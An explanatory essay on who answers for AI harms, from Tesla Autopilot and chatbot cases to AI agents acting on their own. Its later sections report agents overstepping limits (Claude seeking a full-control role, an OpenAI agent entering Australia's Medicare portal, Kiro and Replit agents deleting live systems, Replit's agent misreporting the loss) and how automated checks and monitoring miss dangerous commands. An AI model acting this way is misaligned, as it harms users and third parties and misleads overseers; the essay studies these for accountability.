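In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone, and as he reached for it the car went through a junction at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame because he wasn't looking at the road and had his foot on the accelerator. The plaintiffs said Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had led them to trust it too much.

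In August 2025 a federal jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla had said it would appeal.

This division of blame seems more sensible than assigning it all to the driver. How much Tesla pays also depends heavily on which law applies. Under the EU directive, if a court had found the car defective, it could not have reduced Tesla's liability to the victims on account of McGee's mistake, so they could have claimed the whole $129 million from Tesla. But European courts rarely award punitive damages, so Tesla would have paid less overall.

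In December 2025, California's motor vehicle department adopted a judge's finding that Tesla had misled customers by using the term "Autopilot" in its marketing. The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days, but in February 2026 the department announced that it would not suspend them because Tesla had stopped using the term in its Californian marketing. People injured in crashes get no money from this case, though lawyers may cite the finding when they argue that a driver's excessive trust was foreseeable.

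*Moffatt v. Air Canada* involved a much smaller sum. After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy didn't allow this, and Air Canada refused to refund him. Air Canada suggested to a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 the tribunal rejected this and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt received about C$812, including interest and fees.

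The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but it's hard to see how the tribunal could sensibly have decided otherwise. Air Canada chose to put the chatbot on its website and could have checked its answers. Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the website less than another.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, the defendant is the supplier of the hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and that every employer rejected him. American employment law mainly binds employers, and Workday argued that it wasn't one. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed the case to go ahead on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated the job of rejecting applicants to its software. In May 2025 she let other applicants aged 40 and over join the age discrimination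 claim.

Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated, which Workday denies. But the agent theory makes sense, because a hundred employers may each see only an ordinary rejection, while the supplier can see all of them.

### How much care is reasonable?

Most of these claims still depend on what counts as reasonable care. American courts often use a formula from Learned Hand, a federal judge. Someone is negligent if they omit a precaution and

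B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of the loss.

Suppose that having a second radiologist read a scan costs €15 and would catch one otherwise missed tumour in every 5,000 scans, and that each missed tumour causes €250,000 of harm. The second reading then prevents an average of €50 of harm per scan, so a hospital that omits it is negligent. If better software reduced the misses to one in 25,000, the second reading would prevent only €10 of harm per scan, and the hospital could reasonably omit it. A patient whose tumour the hospital then missed would have no claim in negligence.

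In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, a 2026 proposal in a Harvard law journal, Htin argues that the formula breaks down when a person has to supervise AI. He reasons that a doctor can't verify findings based on patterns that only the software can detect, a problem that resembles Bainbridge's "impossible task". B, the burden of taking precautions, then "effectively approaches infinity", so nobody counts as negligent.

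He would replace this with three sets of duties. Organisations that use AI would have to design the human's role properly, for example by making judges give their own reasoning before they see a risk score, and by training staff on how the system fails. Developers would have to show that their systems are robust. After an unexplained harm, courts would presume the developer was negligent unless it had followed a recognised risk-management standard. Both would have to monitor the system and report its failures, so that after a risk surprised one hospital, others could foresee it.

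The duties on the organisation are the best part of the proposal. They would let the patient ask whether the hospital had given the radiologist enough time and training, instead of asking only whether he should have seen the tumour. But Htin gives up on the formula too quickly. A doctor who can't see what the software detects can still order another test, and the formula can include the price of that test.

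The protection for developers is also too generous if they can get it just by completing the paperwork. A company could follow every step of a risk management standard and still sell software that misses tumours behind the heart. Htin prefers negligence to strict liability partly because he fears that strict liability would make developers liable for every misuse and stifle open-source development. This objection is weaker against the EU directive, which requires a defect and exempts non-commercial open-source software.

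Hospitals could also be negligent for not using AI. In Scientific American's *Intelligent to a Fault*, Nicolas Economou, who runs a legal software company, recalls the *T. J. Hooper* case from the 1930s, in which two barges sank in a storm partly because their owner had not fitted radios to its boats. In another judgment written by Hand, the court held that people must use a new precaution once it is clearly effective. If more trials show that software finds cancers that radiologists miss, a patient might sue a hospital for relying on radiologists alone.

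### Maker, hospital, doctor or fund

Economou suggests that liability should follow control, so a carmaker should bear more liability when the driver has no control. That is a good start, but the person in control may not be able to pay. A fair arrangement has to account for both who can prevent the harm and who can pay for it.

The maker is usually best placed to prevent a defect. It chose the training data, can correct every copy of the software with one update, and can learn from errors at many hospitals. It can also spread the cost of compensation. If hospitals use the software on 10 million scans a year, and defects lead to 50 missed tumours at €250,000 each, compensation comes to €12.5 million, or €1.25 a scan. But a small company might go bankrupt before paying. Prices could also rise under the new law, as a representative of the German chambers of commerce said at a hearing reported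 in the Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026). That may be true, but without the law the injured patients bear the cost.

The software's maker can't control how a hospital uses it. The hospital decides how long a radiologist has for each scan and whether a second one reads it, so the hospital should pay when those decisions cause harm. A public hospital pays out of money meant for other patients, but having to pay gives its managers a reason to look at how their radiologists work.

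The radiologist is the worst choice to bear most of the cost. He could rarely pay €250,000 himself, and he can prevent only the mistakes that a competent person would notice in the time available. Making him answer for more than that would turn him into a moral crumple zone and encourage him to order scans and biopsies that patients don't need. He should still answer for an obvious tumour he missed because he barely looked.

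Insurance pays for harm but does not necessarily prevent it. Htin hopes insurers will charge careful firms less and collect data on accidents. This works only if insurers can tell which firms are careful. An insurer that charges every hospital the same gives none of them a reason to improve.

A compensation fund has the same weakness, but it can help patients who have no other way to get compensation. The EU directive allows member states to set one up, preferably without public money, for victims who can't recover damages from anyone, for instance because the maker is bankrupt. Germany's federation of consumer organisations told the Bundestag hearing that if such cases come to light, the country should create a fund modelled on the one that protects travellers when a tour operator fails.

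For the woman with the tumour, the best arrangement would probably resemble Britain's rules for self-driving cars. An insurer or fund would pay her promptly and then try to recover the money from the maker or the hospital. Public bodies in Denmark, Iceland and France already pay some claims and then pursue manufacturers, according to Legal 500. They have to prove much the same things in court as the patient would have. But a body that has paid 50 such claims can afford experts and check whether all 50 involved the same software.

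## Who answers for AI agents that act on their own

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many actions with little step-by-step direction. The radiologist who missed the tumour had one scan to judge, but an agent can take hundreds of actions before anyone looks at them.

Suppose a letting agency gives an AI agent access to its tenants' accounts, its email and its template for eviction notices. On Monday an employee tells the agent to reduce unpaid rent by the end of the month, then gets on with other work. The agent takes 300 actions, one of which is sending an eviction notice to a woman who paid on time but left a reference number off her payment.

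### Approving a purpose

The employee approved a purpose, and someone at the agency approved a set of permissions. Together these allowed a huge number of actions, most of which neither of them had thought about. The employee never decided to evict anyone, whereas an official who signs a refusal without reading the file has at least put her name to that refusal.

Small error rates also add up. If each action has a probability *p* of causing harm, and the errors are independent, the chance that *n* actions cause at least one harm is:

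1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each action has a one in 1,000 chance of error and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error over 300 actions is about 26 percent. Real errors often aren't independent, since an agent that misreads an account may act on the misreading for the next 50 steps. When errors cluster like this, fewer runs go wrong, but each bad run does more damage.

An agent may also try to use broader permissions than its task requires. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company, which makes the AI model Claude. Someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full control of the account. An automated check stopped it.

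### What each party can see and stop

At least four parties influenced the eviction notice. A developer trained the language model, another company built it into a product for collecting rent, the letting agency deployed the product, and the employee gave the instruction.

| Party | What it can see | What it can limit | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Separate requests to the model | What the model will refuse to do | A customer's access to the model |
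| Product maker | Whole runs, if it keeps records | The agent's tools, and which actions need approval | The product, for every customer |
| Deploying organisation | Effects on its own accounts and customers | The data and systems the agent can reach | Its own agent |
| User | Whatever the product displays | The goal, and sometimes the permissions | The current run, if she is watching |

The employee could have stopped the notice only if she had been watching at the right moment, while the agency could have prevented it on any earlier day by denying the agent access to the template. Perhaps none of the four foresaw this particular notice, and that lack of foresight is where philosophers' responsibility gaps begin. But the agency could easily have foreseen that an agent with an eviction template might send a notice to the wrong person.

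Developers have a limited view of what agents built on their models do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled almost a million actions by agents that the company's customers had built on Claude. Anthropic could not reliably tell which actions belonged to the same run, or whether a financial trade that Claude ordered had happened. It estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73 percent of the actions, and that only 0.8 percent were irreversible. Claude classified the actions and sometimes labeled them as involving a person when they did not, so the 73 percent is an upper limit. The 0.8 percent is reassuring about agents in general but not about the letting agency's agent, because the study counts an email to a customer as irreversible and that agent does little besides send such emails.

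### Approving every step, risky steps or none

The most obvious safeguard is to make the employee approve each action. At ten seconds each, 300 approvals would take her 50 minutes, and she would probably stop reading the requests long before the end.

Anthropic has published data on how people oversee Claude Code, its agent for programmers. At the time of the first study, Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the settings. Anthropic found that new users let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while people who had used it 750 times did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5 percent for people who had used it for around ten sessions.

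Anthropic concludes that experienced users monitor Claude instead of approving its actions. This is plausible, but the figures don't show that users interrupt at the right moments. Users most often interrupted to give Claude technical information or corrections, but some did so because it was slow or doing too much. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more intervention.

The company argues on this basis that laws shouldn't require a person to approve every action. It has a commercial interest in this, since customers get more work out of an agent that doesn't keep stopping. But its later figures are strong evidence against step-by-step approval. Users approved 97 percent of Claude Code's requests for permission, but rejected 39 percent of the plans it showed them for a whole task. Some of those rejections were probably matters of taste, but users were evidently reading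 the plans.

In an experiment commissioned by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task. Partway through, one request for permission was replaced with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. About 17 percent refused early in a session, but only about 5 percent did after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

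Testers refused only six of the commands that the automated check would have allowed. Using both safeguards would therefore have caught 943 commands, compared with 937 for the automated check alone, so the attention of more than a thousand people would have added very little protection. However, the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. A programmer whose own database is at risk might read more carefully.

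Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on most Claude Code plans in August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. The check lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he points out that 11 percent of the dangerous commands would still have got through, and he asks for more independent confirmation. An outside test gives some reason for caution. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the check missed most of the harmful actions in deliberately ambiguous cases.

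An automated check also changes who should answer for a mistake. A user who clicks "yes" to a dangerous command has at least had a chance to refuse it. If the company's software approves the command for her, the company bears more of the responsibility. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Reviewing the work afterwards suits programming, because people can test code before they release it, but it suits the letting agency less well. An employee can correct a wrong entry in an account on Friday, but by then the tenant has spent a week believing that she will lose her home. The agency would do better to let the agent read accounts freely, but have an employee check a sample of its reminders and send every eviction notice herself. If five of the 300 actions are eviction notices, the employee has time to open all five files.

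### Vague goals and dishonest agents

The employee could say that she asked the agent to reduce unpaid rent, not to threaten people who owed nothing. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) gives a reason to be wary of that defence. Its 13 experiments suggest that some people prefer to give instructions that don't mention the dishonest part.

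In the first study, 597 people reported the results of ten private die rolls. They earned one cent for reporting a one, two cents for a two and so on, so they could make money by lying. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups:

- One group reported the rolls themselves, and about 95 percent were honest.
- Another wrote a rule telling a machine what to report for each result, and about 75 percent were honest.
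- A third chose example data to train the machine, and about 50 percent were honest.
- The last group set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", and only about 15 percent were honest.

A second study let 801 people choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed much the same pattern.

It is hard to write the rule "report six whenever the die shows one" without noticing that you are cheating, but easier to miss it when you turn a dial towards profit. Ignorance still isn't a good excuse for people who chose training data, because when the researchers showed the same data to a separate group, the most common prediction of what the machine would do was correct.

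Köbis and colleagues then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language, both for human agents and for language models. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some dishonesty, and people asked machines to be dishonest no more often than they asked humans. In this task and a similar one about declaring income for tax, the models carried out roughly 60 to 95 percent of the instructions to cheat fully, while human agents carried out only roughly 25 to 40 percent, even though refusing cost them money.

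Warnings helped, but an explicit ban on misreporting the die, added to the end of the user's instructions, helped more than a general reminder about fairness. The models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. The sums of money were also tiny. Still, the result matters for responsibility because an employee who refuses to do something dishonest protects other people from her manager. If an agent that never refuses replaces her, nobody is left to object once the manager gives the instruction.

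The person who gives an instruction should answer for more than its literal wording. If she sets a target knowing that the easiest way to reach it is dishonest, she can't fairly blame the agent for acting dishonestly. She can also forbid certain actions, such as threatening anyone whose payments the agent hasn't checked. Employers share this duty because they choose whether staff instruct agents by writing rules or turning dials. Köbis and colleagues advise against any design that makes it easier for people to claim they didn't know how the machine would interpret their instructions.

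### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, an agent OpenAI was running internally got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that somebody had asked the agent to research medical spending. It retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information.

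OpenAI developed the model, deployed the agent and set its task, so it had almost all the control over the agent. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The portal had a security weakness. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, was responsible for its security but had no control over the agent.

OpenAI also disclosed the breach itself, though slowly. Its security team had documented it by 12 August, after reviewing old test and training runs. HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September, and that critics later asked why the company had not raised the breach then. On 10 September OpenAI emailed an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public and checks once a day. Staff saw the email about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office didn't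 hear of it until nine days after OpenAI sent it.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October and conceded that the company's response had not been good enough. He said its models had accessed government sites "in ways they were not directed to", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). That is probably true, but it would be true of nearly any harm an agent does, because agents are meant to work without someone directing each step.

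When asked whether AI had written the email to Services Australia, Kwon said he didn't think so but would check. HotNews.ro cites a *Guardian* report that AI had drafted parts of it, though people reviewed and sent it. A company can reasonably use AI to draft a letter, but it's awkward that the executive answering for the breach didn't know his company had done so.

The consequences for OpenAI have been an apology, bad publicity and a promise of better safeguards. It will probably face no penalty, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*. The lack of a penalty may be fair for a breach whose effect on privacy the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called minor, but the next breach might not be minor.

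On 10 November Albanese's government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* says that Australia will make AI companies report immediately when their models go rogue. The recommendation is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that it creates no duty and sets no start date. The government also plans a safety regulator and legislation in 2027, and will consider a new offence for developers who fail to take reasonable measures to prevent their models from causing harm. It released the recommendations without the review's findings, which sets a poor example when it is asking companies to disclose more.

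### Misconfiguration and user error

OpenAI accepted that its own response was at fault. Meta attributed an intrusion by one of its models during testing to a partner's misconfiguration. A misconfiguration can explain how a model could reach someone else's system, but not why it went in. The partner should answer for the misconfiguration, and Meta should answer for the model's behavior and for how it chose and checked the partner.

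*The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) describes a December 2025 incident in which Amazon's programming agent, Kiro, was assigned to fix a fault in a service that tracks customers' cloud costs. Kiro deleted the live system to rebuild it, which caused a 13-hour outage in mainland China. Amazon called this "user error", saying its engineer's permissions were too broad.

Medsker and Virmani see the engineer as a moral crumple zone, since nobody could have stepped in quickly enough. Amazon had a point about the permissions, which made the deletion possible. But the phrase "user error" leaves out that Amazon also built and deployed the agent, and that its rule requiring two people to approve such changes didn't cover agents.

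An incident on the programming platform Replit in 2025 shows why written instructions aren't enough. The investor Jason Lemkin had told its agent not to touch live data, but the agent wiped a database with records of more than 1,200 executives. It then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data, which he recovered himself. Replit's chief executive later announced changes, including automatic separation of live data from development data. That is a much better safeguard than an instruction because it doesn't depend on the agent following instructions.

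### Names, logs and outside evaluators

Most proposals for agents are meant to make it easier to find out what happened and who should explain it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* advises large organisations to make a named executive accountable for the risks of the organisation's own use of AI. Researchers have also proposed giving agents identifiers, so that someone who receives a strange request can tell whose agent sent it. This would help the tenant, who needs somebody to ring, but it would help much less against people who deliberately misuse agents, because they would remove the identifier.

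Medsker and Virmani want agents' actions logged as they happen, in records that nobody can alter. The Replit case supports this proposal, since the agent's own account of the damage was wrong. They also want the people affected to have access to the logs.

Australia's proposed reporting duty would give companies a deadline for telling the people affected by an incident, and companies that report promptly may get some protection from penalties. Companies now decide for themselves whether to disclose incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a reporting law, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. If the deadline starts only when a company discovers an incident, companies could avoid it by not looking for incidents.

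Outside evaluators could deal with some of that. Anthropic told the October hearing that it had searched its own records and found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems, and an independent evaluator could check such a claim. Evaluators can also make systems safer. After Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's automated check and recommended changes, the share of attacks the check missed fell from 12 to 7 percent. But Anthropic arranged that work itself, whereas Australia's planned regulator would be able to evaluate models without an invitation.

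The main objection to relying on names and logs is that they don't give anyone control. OpenAI had records of its agent's actions from June but took almost two months to find the breach in them. A named executive who can't change the agent's permissions is a moral crumple zone that the organisation has chosen in advance. The conditions for oversight that Gaube and colleagues set out include noticing a problem and having the power to act. A log may help someone notice a problem, if they read it in time, but it doesn't give them the power to act.

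That is a good reason not to rely on names and logs alone, but they are still useful. Without a log, the letting agency might never learn why its agent sent the notice, and the mistake could happen again next month. The named person should be whoever decides what the agent may do, and she should be able to remove its access to the eviction template the same day, without asking the supplier or waiting for a meeting.
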